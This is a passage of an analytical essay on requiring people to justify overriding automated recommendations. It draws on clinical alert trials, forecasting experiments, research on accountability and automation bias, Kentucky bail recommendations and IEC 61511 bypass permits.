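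The rate of inappropriate prescribing fell by more than three quarters in the justification group, but about 60% of that fall would probably have happened without the prompt. Clinicians who never saw any of the interventions also cut their rate by 11 points. They had taken the course and knew that researchers were counting their prescriptions, and prescribing may have been falling anyway. The prompt itself lowered the rate by about 7 points, or one fewer unnecessary antibiotic for every 14 visits of this kind, which is still a worthwhile effect for a text box.

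However, we can't attribute all 7 points to giving a reason. The control group saw no alert, whereas the justification group got an interruption, a reminder of the guideline, a box to fill in and a warning about what the record would show. The trial tested these parts together, so any one of them might have caused most of the difference.

In an earlier pilot, inappropriate prescribing fell sharply even without the prompt. Persell, Doctor and colleagues (2016), in *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, tried the same three interventions with 28 clinicians at one Chicago clinic. Inappropriate prescribing fell from 24.7% of visits to 5.2% in a year. It fell by 17.5 percentage points among the 14 clinicians who had the justification prompt and by 23.5 points among the 14 who did not. After adjustment for each clinician's earlier prescribing and the other two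 interventions, the odds ratio for the prompt was 0.98, with an interval from 0.42 to 2.29.

Most of those 28 clinicians had at least one intervention. Four had none, and their rate fell by 8.6 points, compared with 8.0 points for the three who had only the justification prompt. These groups are far too small to show that the prompt is useless, and rates were already near 5%, which left little room for improvement. Among ten doctors at the same clinic who had not joined the study, the rate fell only from 35.3% to 28.6%. The researchers suspect that participants changed their behaviour because they knew they were being monitored, whichever intervention they received. Volunteers may also have been keener to change than colleagues who did not join.

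### After the prompts were gone

The prompt's effect mostly faded after it was removed, which suggests that it hadn't taught clinicians anything lasting about antibiotics. Linder, Doctor and colleagues followed the practices in the main trial for 12 months after switching the interventions off. *Effect of Stopping Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing* (Infection Control Today, 2017) reports that inappropriate prescribing rose relative to the control practices. It rose from 6.1% to 10.2% in the justification group and continued to fall in the control group, from 14.2% to 11.8%, so the gap shrank from about 8 points to less than 2.

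In a conference talk covered by The Hospitalist, Linder described the results as durable, particularly for the interventions that relied on social motivation. The two accounts are easier to reconcile if we separate change over time from difference between groups. Prescribing in the justification practices had stayed down, at 10.2%, less than half the starting rate. But the control practices had fallen to nearly the same level without the prompt. *Antibiotic Prescribing Interventions Should Be Long-term* (2017) quotes the researchers' warning that the remaining effects might shrink further. They advised institutions to consider keeping such interventions in place. This suggests that the prompt restrains clinicians while it is in place more than it teaches them a lasting habit, so it takes up their time for as long as it works.

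### A test of the reason box by itself

A later trial came closer to isolating the effect of requiring a reason. *Effect of Different Interventions to Help Primary Care Clinicians Avoid Unsafe Opioid Prescribing* (Kraemer, Althouse and colleagues, 2022) covered 525 clinicians in 48 practices belonging to three American health systems. Their 22,616 patients had new pain, such as a sore back or joint, and had not received an opioid in the past year. In every practice, including the control practices, ordering an opioid for one of these patients triggered an alert with a short checklist of safe-prescribing advice and a link for ordering other treatments. Half the practices also required clinicians to type a justification and told them it would be visible in the patient's record. Unlike the antibiotic alert, this one did not warn clinicians that a missing justification would be recorded, because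 the health systems' software committees had asked the team to leave that out.

Patients received an opioid at 4.2% of visits in the control practices and 3.6% in the practices with only the justification requirement. Across all the practices with the requirement, the adjusted odds ratio was 0.74, with an interval from 0.46 to 1.18, so the requirement may have cut the odds of a prescription by about half or raised them slightly. The team had planned for about 20% of patients to receive an opioid, but only 3.1% did, so the trial had much less power than intended. The unadjusted odds ratio was 0.79, with an interval that excluded 1, but it does not account for large differences between practices. Some prescribed no opioids to these patients, while one prescribed them at 9.5% of visits.

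Half the practices also received monthly emails comparing each clinician with others, and the researchers did report an effect for these, with an adjusted odds ratio of 0.60 (0.38 to 0.96). But the emails may not have caused the difference, because they didn't start until several months into the trial and the odds ratio was already 0.60 before then. Clinicians may have been anticipating the feedback, or these practices may simply have prescribed fewer opioids from the start. The team could not obtain accurate data from before the trial to determine which, and the figure for justifications is uncertain for the same reason.

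Across all four groups, clinicians went ahead with the opioid in 394 of the 447 cases in which they saw the guideline (88%). According to UPMC, one of the three health systems, the researchers speculated that the physicians had already weighed the options and decided by then. A prompt at the end of an order comes after the conversation with the patient, so changing the decision may mean reopening a discussion that both of them thought was over.

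### Tests for older patients

The prompt did better in a trial about tests that older people often don't need. Persell, Petito and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing Care Overuse in Older Patients Using Professional Norms and Accountability*, studied 371 clinicians in 60 practices of one health system around Chicago. They targeted three habits:

- screening men aged 76 or over for prostate cancer with a PSA blood test
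- testing the urine of women aged 65 or over without a specific reason
- using drugs to push blood sugar too low in people with diabetes aged 75 or over

All the clinicians took a short online course. Those outside the control group also saw alerts describing possible harms and good practice. One alert included a statement that most of the system's primary care doctors rarely or never used the PSA test in men over 75. For the PSA and urine tests, clinicians who went ahead had to explain why, and their text appeared in the patient's chart under the heading "Testing Justification". If they left the box empty, the software noted that in the chart, as in the antibiotic trial. Clinicians who saw the diabetes alert were not asked for a reason.

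After 18 months, the alert group's annual rate of PSA testing had improved on the control group's by 8.7 tests per 100 patients (95% interval 7.1 to 10.2). For urine testing the difference was 5.5 per 100 (3.6 to 7.0), and for diabetes overtreatment it was 1.4 (0.03 to 2.9).

The reason box may not explain why the first two effects were larger. Not ordering a test is easier than taking a patient off a drug that seems to be working, so the diabetes alert might have had a smaller effect even with a reason box. In the PSA trial, the researchers' model showed testing falling by only 0.4 per 100 patients in the alert group and rising by 8.2 in the control group, so almost all of the benefit came from avoiding a rise that occurred elsewhere. An error in the randomization had also left the groups unequal, with clinics in the alert group starting at an average of 30.9 PSA tests per 100 patients and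 control clinics at 18.7. Unusually high and low rates tend to drift back towards the average, which would make the alerts look more effective than they were. The researchers compared changes rather than final rates, but that doesn't remove this problem.

The clearest sign of harm came from the alert with no reason box. Among patients whose diabetes had previously been very tightly controlled, dangerously high blood sugar readings became slightly more common in the alert group, by 0.47 per 100 patients (0.04 to 1.20). The researchers found no increase in emergency care for urinary infections. An increase might have meant that doctors were skipping urine tests their patients needed.

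HealthDay's *Effect of Behavioral Intervention on Reducing Care Overuse in Seniors Not Sustained* (2025) reports that in the year after the team switched the alerts off, the effect on PSA testing did not last but the effect on urine testing did. Both tests had the same kind of prompt, so the difference probably lies in the tests themselves or the routines around them. As in the antibiotic trial, the control clinicians saw no alert, so neither result isolates the effect of having to give a reason. Samal and colleagues' study of a blood-pressure alert has the same limitation, since the doctors in its comparison group had neither the reminder nor the request for a reason.

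### Did doctors relabel their patients?

A doctor can avoid a prompt without changing the treatment. The antibiotic alert appeared only for certain diagnoses, and the software suppressed it if the patient's record listed certain chronic illnesses. A doctor who wanted to prescribe without explaining could have recorded pneumonia instead of bronchitis. The recorded number of inappropriate prescriptions would then fall, although patients would be taking as many antibiotics as before.

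Persell, Doctor and colleagues checked whether doctors in their Chicago pilot were changing diagnoses to justify antibiotics. If they had been, illnesses that don't call for antibiotics should have made up a smaller share of respiratory visits, but their share rose slightly, from 26.0% to 28.7%. The share of visits for sinusitis and sore throats, which sometimes justify antibiotics, barely changed. Prescribing for all respiratory diagnoses combined also fell, from 38.7% of visits to 24.2%, and changing diagnoses could not have caused that. This is good evidence that the overall fall was real, but weaker evidence that the prompt caused it, because only half of the 28 clinicians had the prompt and all of them knew that researchers were watching.

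The trial with older patients allows another rough check. Persell, Petito and colleagues counted a urine test as unnecessary if the record contained no diagnostic code for a relevant symptom or other specific reason. A doctor could therefore improve the figures by adding a code, and the researchers acknowledge that their data can't cleanly separate too much testing from too little documentation. But they do report how many women had a urine test in the year before the alerts and in the last year of the trial, and how many of those tests had no specific reason on record. Subtracting the second number from the first in each year gives the number with a recorded reason.

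| Women with a urine test | Year to February 2020 | Year to February 2022 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert group, specific reason coded | 3,908 | 3,232 | −17% |
| Alert group, no specific reason | 1,985 | 1,032 | −48% |
| Control group, specific reason coded | 3,752 | 3,408 | −9% |
| Control group, no specific reason | 1,406 | 1,127 | −20% |

Most of the reduction seems to have come from women not having the test. If doctors had mostly kept testing and added codes, the first row should have gone up, but it fell by more than in the control group. Some relabelling could still have occurred, masked by a larger fall in testing, and these are raw counts, not adjusted for differences between the groups.

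Neither check covers a prompt that accepts only one answer. The nearly hard stop on warfarin let an order through if the prescriber stated that the antibiotic was to prevent *Pneumocystis* pneumonia. A doctor in a hurry therefore had a strong reason to enter that indication even if it was false.

### The good overrides that people give up

Researchers who count only cancelled orders treat every cancellation as an improvement, which is reasonable if the alert is nearly always right. The antibiotic trials focused on illnesses that antibiotics seldom help, and the alert was not shown for many patients who might be exceptions, so a prompt that discouraged prescribing was unlikely to deprive many people of treatment they needed.

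Most medication alerts are not like this. In Park and colleagues' sample from Seoul, 340 of 355 overrides were right for the patient. If a reason box had stopped one override in ten, good and bad alike, it would have prevented one or two mistakes and about 34 good decisions. To be worth having there, the box would need to discourage bad overrides far more than good ones, and a fall in the override rate can't show whether it does.

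The clinical trials offer only partial evidence about harm to patients. The four treatments delayed by the nearly hard stop were discovered because the ethics board had insisted on monitoring. In the Chicago pilot, Persell and colleagues examined 18 cases in which a patient went home without an antibiotic and returned within 30 days with a bacterial infection. A physician who didn't know which intervention the clinician had received judged that an antibiotic at the first visit might have helped in eight of them. None of those eight patients died or had a long hospital stay, and the cases were spread evenly across the groups. That is reassuring, but the review would have missed anyone who recovered slowly at home or went to another clinic. The opioid trial measured only prescriptions, so it can't show whether patients who left without an opioid were in more pain.

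Forecasting is a better place to measure both sides because the true figure is eventually known. Many companies use software to predict demand for their products from past sales, and managers can then change the prediction. A change helps if the manager has information that the software lacks, such as a planned sales promotion. It usually makes the prediction worse if the manager is reacting to random ups and downs in sales.

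In *Improving the voluntary integration of statistical forecasts and judgment* (2000), Goodwin tested three ways of encouraging people to change statistical forecasts only when the change was useful. One made the statistical forecast the default, so that people had to ask explicitly to change it. Another required them to record a reason for each change. The third had them enter an adjustment, such as "plus 40", instead of a whole new forecast. The first two led people to make better use of the statistical forecasts and improved accuracy, while the third was less successful.

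*Restrictiveness and guidance in support systems* (Goodwin, Fildes and colleagues, 2011) reports that, in the earlier experiment, having to give a reason significantly reduced unnecessary changes without making people less likely to make beneficial ones. A justification requirement is supposed to have this effect, but none of the clinical trials measured it directly. The paper also reports that simply asking "Do you wish to make an adjustment?" reduced unnecessary changes, so part of the benefit may come from making people stop and choose, whether or not they explain the choice.

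Goodwin and colleagues tested something closer to a hard stop in their own experiment. Participants forecast a product's sales for 41 months, nine of which included a promotion. For one group, the software blocked any adjustment below a certain size, on the theory that small changes are usually reactions to noise. This group made fewer unnecessary changes but also fewer useful ones. Some of its adjustments became too large, and its forecasts were less accurate. A second group received advice on when to adjust but often ignored it, and its forecasts were no more accurate than those of people without restrictions or advice.

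The 2000 experiment is encouraging, but people in an experiment aren't under pressure from a sales director who wants a higher number. Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, examined more than 60,000 forecasts at four British-based companies and surveyed 149 forecasters. They recommend recording an explicit reason for every adjustment to a forecast. In the survey, 69% of companies claimed to record the reasons for adjustments, but none of the four companies that the researchers observed did so effectively. The forecasters could explain almost any movement in a sales graph, including random ones. For example, they attributed one rise to customers stocking up before a price increase, and attributed the lack of a similar rise before the previous year's increase to high interest rates.

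## Why the cost of a reason and its reader matter

The forecasters in Goodwin's experiment made fewer pointless changes when they had to record a reason, but the prescribers in the first warfarin trial behaved much the same whether or not they had to respond to the alert. This may be partly because giving a reason takes more effort in some systems than in others. A short calculation shows how that effort affects the decision.

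Suppose an alert warns a doctor against a prescription, and the doctor thinks there is a probability q that the alert is wrong. Three costs matter:

- A is the cost of following the machine when it is wrong, such as leaving an infection untreated.
- B is the cost of overruling the machine when it is right, such as muscle damage from two drugs that interact.
- c is the cost of giving a reason, in time and trouble.

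A doctor who follows the alert can expect to lose qA. A doctor who overrides it can expect to lose (1 − q)B + c. Overriding is better when qA is greater than (1 − q)B + c, which rearranges to:

q > (B + c) / (A + B)

If A and B are both 10 and a reason costs nothing, the threshold is 0.5, so the doctor overrides whenever the alert is more likely wrong than right. If a reason costs 2, the threshold rises to 12/20, or 0.6. The requirement therefore changes the doctor's decision, from overriding the alert to following it, only when q is between 0.5 and 0.6.

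Some of these doubtful overrides are right and others are wrong. If doctors are considering 100 of them with q at 0.55, and their estimates are accurate, the alert is wrong 55 times. If the requirement deters all 100 overrides, the doctors follow 55 wrong alerts, for a total loss of 550. If they had overridden all 100, they would have overruled 45 correct alerts, for a loss of 450, so the requirement increases the loss by 100.

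Requiring a reason helps if the doctors are overconfident. If the alert was wrong in only 40 of the 100 cases, deterring the overrides reduces the loss from 600 to 400. The doctors know no more about their patients than before. The loss falls only because they follow the alert more often, and the alert was right in most of these cases.

McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, derive the same threshold for someone who pays a fixed cost to depart from a recommendation. They point out that if the cost is high enough, people will follow a recommendation they know to be wrong, which happens in the example when c reaches 10. The same cost matters less when the stakes are higher. If A and B are both 100, a reason that costs 2 raises the threshold only from 0.5 to 0.51. A fixed cost therefore mostly discourages overrides of minor warnings,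 at least for doctors who weigh harm to the patient as heavily as their own inconvenience.

If the system accepts any keystroke as a reason, c is close to zero and the threshold returns to 0.5. A physician in Riyadh who typed "Gjgfh" met the requirement with almost no effort. The nearly hard stop on warfarin took much more effort to get past because it often required a phone call to a pharmacist.

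### When someone reads the reason

If colleagues can read the reason, as in the antibiotic trial, some reasons are harder for a doctor to give than others. "Angioedema to ACE!" is quick to type and hard to criticise. "Patient insisted" is just as quick to type, but a doctor might not want colleagues to see it.

Suppose a reason that reads well costs the doctor 0.5 and one that reads badly costs 6. With A and B still at 10, the threshold is 0.525 for a doctor whose reason reads well and 0.8 for a doctor whose reason reads badly. The table compares this with a fixed cost of 2, which sets the threshold at 0.6 for everyone. If no reason were required, all four doctors would override.

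| Basis for the override | Doctor's q | With a fixed cost | How the reason reads | With a reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A test result rules out the danger | 0.90 | Overrides | Well | Overrides |
| A hurried guess that it will be fine | 0.65 | Overrides | Badly | Follows the alert |
| Long knowledge of the patient, hard to describe | 0.75 | Overrides | Badly | Follows the alert |
| A habit, defended with a stock phrase | 0.55 | Follows the alert | Well | Overrides |

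The fixed effort of giving a reason separates these doctors by confidence, while having a reader separates them by how well they can defend themselves. In the second row, having a reader is an improvement if the hurried doctor's 0.65 is too high, which it probably is if the doctor wouldn't be willing to write down any of the grounds for it. Trying to write the reason may even lower the doctor's estimate, which would improve the doctor's judgment.

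The last two rows show how a reader can make the sorting worse. The doctor who knows the patient well gives up an override that had a 75% chance of being right, while the doctor with the stock phrase keeps one that was only slightly more likely to be right than wrong. A visible reason is a good filter only if sound overrides usually come with reasons that seem good to the reader and unsound ones usually don't.

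The reader also has to be able to tell a good reason from a bad one. "Benefit outweighs risk" may satisfy a colleague who has no time to open the chart, but not a pharmacist who has the test results. If doctors learn that nobody reads their reasons, giving any reason takes only the effort of typing it.

### What accountability does to thinking

Psychologists define accountability as the expectation of having to answer to someone. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, review a large body of research on its effects, and the results are mixed. In some experiments, accountability made people's probability estimates more accurate and led them to take contrary evidence more seriously. In others, it made people defensive, more likely to persist with a failing course of action, and more easily distracted by irrelevant information.

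Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, tested a model that explains some of this variation. It predicts three responses:

- **Conformity.** People who know what their audience thinks, and haven't committed themselves, save effort by moving towards the audience's view.
- **Self-criticism.** People who don't know what the audience thinks, and haven't committed themselves, consider several sides of the question and look for objections in advance.
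- **Bolstering.** People who have already committed themselves put their effort into defending what they decided.

Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, reports that Lerner and Tetlock's 1999 review of the research found that accountability usually helps most when people learn of it before they decide and don't know the audience's views. It also helps if people expect the audience to care about accuracy.

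A typical override prompt meets these conditions poorly. The doctor has already placed the order, and the alert makes the preferred answer obvious. On this model, doctors will tend to cancel the order unless they are committed to it, in which case they will look for something to write to justify it. They can do either without reconsidering the case. However, a doctor who sees the same prompt every week comes to expect it, and may start thinking about the reason while still talking to the patient. The antibiotic trial ran for 18 months, so its prompt may have worked partly this way.

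Having to answer for a decision can also make people more confident in it. *Do the Right Thing*, a study of advertising professionals, found that accountability increased confidence in predictions whether or not the predictions were accurate. If writing a reason does the same to a doctor, the doctor's q rises along with the threshold, which could cancel the effect of the requirement.

It also matters whether people must justify how they reached a decision (process accountability) or answer for how it turned out (outcome accountability). Requiring a reason for an override is a form of process accountability. Tetlock and Mellers report a concern that process accountability systems can turn into rituals in which people spend their effort on looking rigorous.

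In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) compared process and outcome accountability over ten months. They randomly assigned more than a thousand volunteers in a forecasting tournament to one, the other, both or neither. The forecasters could answer up to 137 questions about world events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a given date. Those under process accountability had to follow guidelines for good forecasting, such as looking up how often similar events had happened before.

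Accountable forecasters were more accurate than the others. Outcome accountability improved accuracy more than process accountability did, and the gap grew over time. But people who read the explanations written under process accountability made better forecasts. Chang and colleagues had expected this, because people who must defend their thinking have to explain what they would otherwise leave unsaid. The forecasters weren't overruling a machine, and they got clear answers to their questions, which doctors often don't. Still, the experiment suggests that written reasons may help their readers more than their writers.

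### Accountability and automation bias

The closest laboratory evidence on automation comes from simulated flying. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka describes an experiment in which 80 students each completed eight short flights. They had to keep a symbol on target while watching gauges and a map. Half of them also had a computer aid that announced events and told them how to respond. Out of 100 events, the aid missed six and gave wrong instructions for another six. The students knew that the aid could make mistakes and that the gauges and map were always right.

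They still followed an average of 3.9 of the six wrong instructions, and only one student followed none. They also missed 2.4 of the six events that the aid had missed, compared with 0.2 for students with no aid. The aid was useful overall, since students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events and those without it to about 84.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick then tested whether accountability would reduce these mistakes. In their experiment, published in 2000, people who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions followed fewer wrong instructions from the aid and missed fewer of the events that it failed to announce.

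Other experiments had similar results. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a test in which 52 students picked out targets in a simulated combat task, with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more mistakes only when they were not accountable. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, found less bias among people who felt accountable. This result is weaker evidence for imposing a rule, because conscientious people may both feel more accountable and check their instruments more often.

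Wilkins notes that in earlier experiments a researcher was present as an authority figure, which is rare at work. To test accountability without one, Wilkins had 40 people play a computer game with an automated partner. Half expected an interview afterwards, and the others believed nobody was collecting data. The groups differed in their scores and in how much they shared with the partner, but this might have been because the first group believed someone was watching, rather than because they expected to explain anything.

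The students in the 2000 flight experiment had to answer for their performance, and following a wrong instruction from the aid counted against them as much as ignoring a correct one. They therefore had reason to check the gauges before doing either. Most override prompts, by contrast, ask for a reason only when someone rejects the automation's advice.

### When only disagreement needs explaining

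A one-sided requirement makes people give a reason only when they disagree with the machine, so c in the formula applies only to overriding. Someone who is unsure or tired can avoid giving a reason by agreeing. The requirement could therefore increase automation bias while reducing careless overrides.

People may also be blamed later for disagreeing with a recommendation. In McLaughlin and Spiess's main model, a decision-maker fears being wrong after going against a recommendation. Their leading example is a judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. If the algorithm recommends jail and the judge releases a defendant who then commits a crime, the judge is in more trouble than if there had been no recommendation. A judge who wrongly jails someone seldom gets in trouble, because nobody sees how the defendant would have behaved if released.

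Call this extra loss D. The judge pays it only if the override turns out to be a mistake, so the threshold becomes:

q > (B + D) / (A + B + D)

With A and B at 10, a D of 5 gives a threshold of 0.6, the same as a reason that costs 2. But fear of blame has most effect on judges who are unsure. A judge who is certain that the recommendation is wrong expects no blame and will overrule it however large D gets.

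McLaughlin and Spiess illustrate the loss with an example. The judge and the algorithm each have a separate clue about the defendant, scored from 0 to 1, with every score equally likely. The defendant will misbehave if the two scores add up to 1 or more. The algorithm recommends jail if its own score is above 0.5, and the judge sees the recommendation but not the algorithm's score. Suppose A and B are both 10 and the judge has no fear of blame. When the algorithm recommends jail, the judge's best rule is to release the defendant if the judge's own score is 0.25 or lower. If D is 10, that cutoff falls to 0.167.

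| Per 100 defendants the algorithm would jail | No fear of blame | D = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 25.0 | 16.7 |
| Released and then misbehave | 6.3 | 2.8 |
| Jailed but would have behaved | 6.3 | 11.1 |
| Total mistakes | 12.5 | 13.9 |

A judge who fears blame makes fewer of the mistakes that reach the newspapers but more mistakes overall. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that, in their model, this fear can never improve decisions and can make giving the judge a recommendation worse than giving none. The proof assumes that the judge and the algorithm's designer agree about how bad each of the two basic mistakes is. If the judge was already too willing to release people, fear of blame might correct for that, as the effort of giving a reason can correct for overconfidence.

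### Bail in Kentucky

A recommendation can also protect the person who follows it, because some of the blame for a bad decision may go to whoever designed the recommendation. Suppose this protection lowers A from 10 to 6. The threshold for overriding then rises from 0.5 to 10/16, or about 0.63, even if giving a reason is no burden.

Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, looks for this effect among judges in Kentucky. The state has used risk assessments before trial since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed. During the period Albright studied, from March 2011 to June 2013, a court officer added up points for factors such as missed court dates and pending cases, then phoned a judge, who set bail within a few minutes. The points placed each defendant at low, moderate or high risk. In June 2011 a new law kept the scoring method the same but added a recommendation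 that judges not require money to release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants.

Judges who wanted to set money bail anyway had to give a reason, but a few words to the officer on the phone, such as "flight risk", were enough.

The risk levels were already available, so the recommendation should have changed very little if it mattered only for the information it carried. Albright compared about 131,000 cases from before and after the change, with high-risk defendants, who got no recommendation, as the control group. Before the change, judges had granted release without money bail in about 31% of low-risk and moderate-risk cases. The recommendation raised that by 15 percentage points, or about half.

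Some of the increase may be due to the risk levels themselves, because the new law also required judges to consider them, which had been optional. Albright estimates that judges were already using them in about 80% of cases. After adjusting for the remaining cases, Albright finds that the recommendation increased release without money bail by 30% to 40% among defendants near the line between moderate and high risk. Albright also looked at people charged with minor offences who had no risk factors. Judges learned nothing new from these defendants' low scores, but their rate of release without money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points.

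Albright concludes that the results fit the idea that the recommendation protected judges from blame. Judges in New York have similarly defended themselves in court by saying that they released people only because the law forced them to. But the Kentucky recommendation came from the state legislature, and some judges may have followed it because they thought it was their duty, regardless of blame. The requirement to give a reason came with the recommendation, so their effects can't be separated. Giving a reason took only a few spoken words, so the requirement probably explains only a small part of the change.

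Judges still required money in more than half of the cases where the recommendation was against it. Virginia's judges also resisted a risk tool that recommended some offenders for diversion, meaning a sentence other than prison or jail. The median judge diverted only about 40% of the offenders it recommended (American Constitution Society, 2018). The state's overall diversion rate barely changed, from 34% to 33%, so a recommendation doesn't always change what judges do.

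The change in Kentucky may not have lasted either. Criminal Legal News' *Risk Assessment Tools Perpetuate Inherent Biases and Prejudices* reports that more than half of the early increase in releases had disappeared by 2016, and that nobody oversaw how judges used or rejected the assessments. The decline is consistent with judges having learned that departing from the recommendation had no consequences. But the law had also changed to give them more leeway, which may be the whole explanation.

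A brief spoken reason can also hide what drives a decision. The Intercept (2020) describes a 2019 study which found that Kentucky judges were more likely to override a moderate risk score and set cash bail when the defendant was Black. The study had to compare the decisions themselves to find this pattern, because a judge could cite "flight risk" for any defendant and a record of such phrases would not have revealed it.

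### Asking for reasons on both sides

An obvious remedy for a one-sided requirement is to ask for a reason when people accept the recommendation too. The doctor then overrides when qA + c is greater than (1 − q)B + c. Because c is on both sides, it cancels, and the threshold returns to 0.5. The requirement no longer favours the machine, and a doctor about to follow a wrong alert has to look at the case long enough to say why.

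Requiring a reason for accepting a recommendation as well as for overriding it balances the effort only if both reasons are equally hard to give. Anyone who accepts can say that the system recommended it. Designers could reject that answer and ask for a fact about the patient, but the alert text often supplies one. None of the clinical trials in the previous section asked for a reason when someone accepted a recommendation. The flight experiment is the best evidence for requiring both, but its participants had to answer for their overall performance, which is a stronger demand than filling in a box.

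Requiring reasons for acceptances as well as overrides adds more work the more often people agree with the machine. The doctors in the Seoul sample accepted only 27 of 382 alerts, so asking them to explain acceptances too would have added about 8% to the number of reasons. In a system whose advice people accept 95% of the time, people would have to write 20 times as many reasons as if they explained only overrides, and most would soon be boilerplate.

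### Asking for a judgment first

Another option is to have people record their own view before they see the machine's. McLaughlin and Spiess cite two studies, by Green and Chen and by Fogliato and colleagues, in which people followed an algorithm's advice less closely if they had first made a provisional judgment. Reviewers can also see who changed their mind after seeing the advice, which they can't tell from an ordinary override log.

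But following advice less closely helps only when the advice is wrong. Tetlock and colleagues' model suggests a danger, since people who have committed to an answer tend to defend it. A radiologist who has written "no tumour" may be slower to accept a correct warning than one who has written nothing. Asking for a rough probability instead of a verdict might make it easier for the radiologist to change their mind.

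This remedy suits predictions and risk scores better than prescribing alerts. The doctor's order triggers a drug interaction alert, so the doctor's first judgment is already on record when the alert appears.

### Changing the advice

McLaughlin and Spiess propose changing the algorithm's recommendations. If judges are too afraid to overrule a recommendation to jail, the algorithm should make that recommendation less often. It could also give no recommendation in borderline cases, where its advice is least useful and the judge's own knowledge may be most useful. They prove that an algorithm with a neutral "don't know" option can always be set up so that the final decisions are at least as good, on average, as those of the human or the machine alone. This holds only if nobody blames the judge for mistakes made without a recommendation and the judge correctly understands what the lack of a recommendation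 means.

A more troubling possibility is to distort the advice to steer the person. *Decision-aid or Controller?* (Xu and Dean, 2023) gives the example of a loan manager who underrates high probabilities. The algorithm estimates an 80% chance that an applicant will repay, but the manager would treat that as 67%. If the algorithm displays 94% instead, the manager treats that as 80%. Once people realise that the figures are distorted, they stop taking them at face value, and in the paper's model the algorithm can then convey only a rough range.

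Shading the estimate would also make the override log less accurate. A manager who rejects the 94% might have agreed with the algorithm's actual estimate, but the log would still count the rejection as a disagreement.

### Reviewing a sample

An organisation could closely review a random sample of overrides instead of requiring a reason for each one. If a review costs the doctor 20 in time and possible embarrassment, and one override in ten is reviewed, the expected cost per override is 2. That raises the threshold to 0.6, as a compulsory reason costing 2 does, but nine overrides in ten need no explanation. A reviewer with few cases can also check the patient's chart, so a stock phrase is less likely to pass, and a doctor who struggled to describe a good reason has a chance to explain it.

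Reviewing a sample of decisions fits the psychology of accountability better than a prompt does. People know before they decide that they may have to explain themselves, and they can't satisfy a reviewer who has no stake in the machine simply by agreeing with the machine. The sample has to include decisions to accept as well as decisions to override. Reviewing only overrides would recreate the one-sided requirement, and reviewing only those that ended badly would create the fear that McLaughlin and Spiess describe.

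They also point out that people who evaluate a judge's reasoning often know more about the outcome than the judge did, which may affect how they judge the reasoning. Reviewers should therefore assess the decision before they learn what happened. Hindsight can also distort the doctor's own account, so the organisation could ask for a short note immediately after a randomly chosen decision, once the doctor can no longer change the decision to avoid explaining it.

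## Reasons given beforehand: permits to bypass industrial interlocks

Applying for a permit to bypass an interlock takes much more effort than picking a phrase from a menu, and the person who reads the reason can refuse the request. But a technician can bypass the interlock without telling anyone.

Plants sometimes need to bypass interlocks so that engineers can test and repair safety sensors without shutting down the whole process. Some interlocks also interfere with startup, when temperatures and pressures are still outside their normal range.

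### An authorised bypass, step by step

IEC 61511 is the main international standard for automatic safety systems in chemical plants and refineries. IEC's catalogue (2026) lists the 2016 edition, with a 2017 amendment, as the current version of the main part. Instrumentation Tools' *Safety Bypass and Override* quotes the standard's clauses on bypassing, and Automation Forum's *IEC 61511 Safety Bypass and Override* describes who usually does what.

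Suppose a sensor cuts off the feed to a vessel when the pressure gets too high. The sensor has started giving false readings, and a technician wants to replace it without stopping the plant.

1. **Request.** A maintenance engineer names the sensor, the shutdown it controls and the work to be done.
2. **Stated reason.** The sensor is faulty, and replacing it would otherwise shut down the plant.
3. **Risk assessment.** Engineers work out what could raise the pressure during the job. The standard lets the plant keep running only if a hazard analysis finds that other measures reduce the risk enough.
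4. **Substitute protection.** An operator watches a second gauge, ready to stop the feed by hand. The bypass should leave alarms and manual shutdown controls working.
5. **Approval.** The operations team confirms that the plant is running steadily, and a safety engineer checks that the bypass won't disable anything else. A senior manager decides on very risky or unusually long bypasses.
6. **Time limit.** The operator must know the maximum time that the bypass can last.
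7. **Log entry.** The plant records the bypass in a log and shows it on a display.
8. **Restoration.** The technician removes the bypass, and someone checks that the shutdown works again.
9. **Audit.** Someone later checks whether staff followed the procedure.

The standard's clause on the log requires plants to record the status of every bypass, but it doesn't mention the reason. *Management of Change*, a safety bulletin from the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board, quotes an example from 1989 of industry guidance that does. Under that guidance, anyone planning to depart from normal practice should explain what they want to do, why it is necessary, what precautions they will take and how long it will last.

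The other steps make the reason easier to check. If the technician says the sensor is faulty, someone can test it, and the bypass should end once a replacement works. If the technician gave only a stock phrase such as "benefit outweighs risk", no one would know what to test or when the bypass should end.

Giving a reason in advance is most useful when the reader knows something that the writer doesn't. In 1998, a power cut at a refinery in Washington State left a large drum partly filled with hot, tarry oil. Two days later, the supervisor and operators met and decided it was safe to open. The bottom of the drum felt cool, and sensors on the outside showed about 230°F instead of the usual 800°F. But the core was still hot, and when workers opened the drum, the escaping vapour burst into flames and killed six people. The crew had a sincere and specific reason, but there was no engineer at the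 meeting who could have shown that it was wrong. The US Chemical Safety Board notes that heat calculations would have given a cooling time of weeks.

The same bulletin shows the danger of a very short entry. At a detergent-chemicals plant in Baltimore, a supervisor left the night shift a one-line instruction to clear a blocked reactor with steam. The supervisor meant a short burst, but the night shift applied steam continuously, and the reactor exploded, injuring four people. Neither accident involved a bypassed interlock, but both crews departed from normal practice without the written review that a permit requires.

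An audit can also test the assumptions behind an approval. Grone (2019), in *Requirements for IEC 61511 best practice compliance*, describes a refinery heater whose designers expected the fuel pressure to drop dangerously about once every 30 years. An auditor found that it had happened five times in the past five years, because budget cuts had led the plant to change a filter less often. Anyone who approved a bypass using the original estimate would have thought these drops were about 30 times rarer than they were.

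### How often people defeat machine guards

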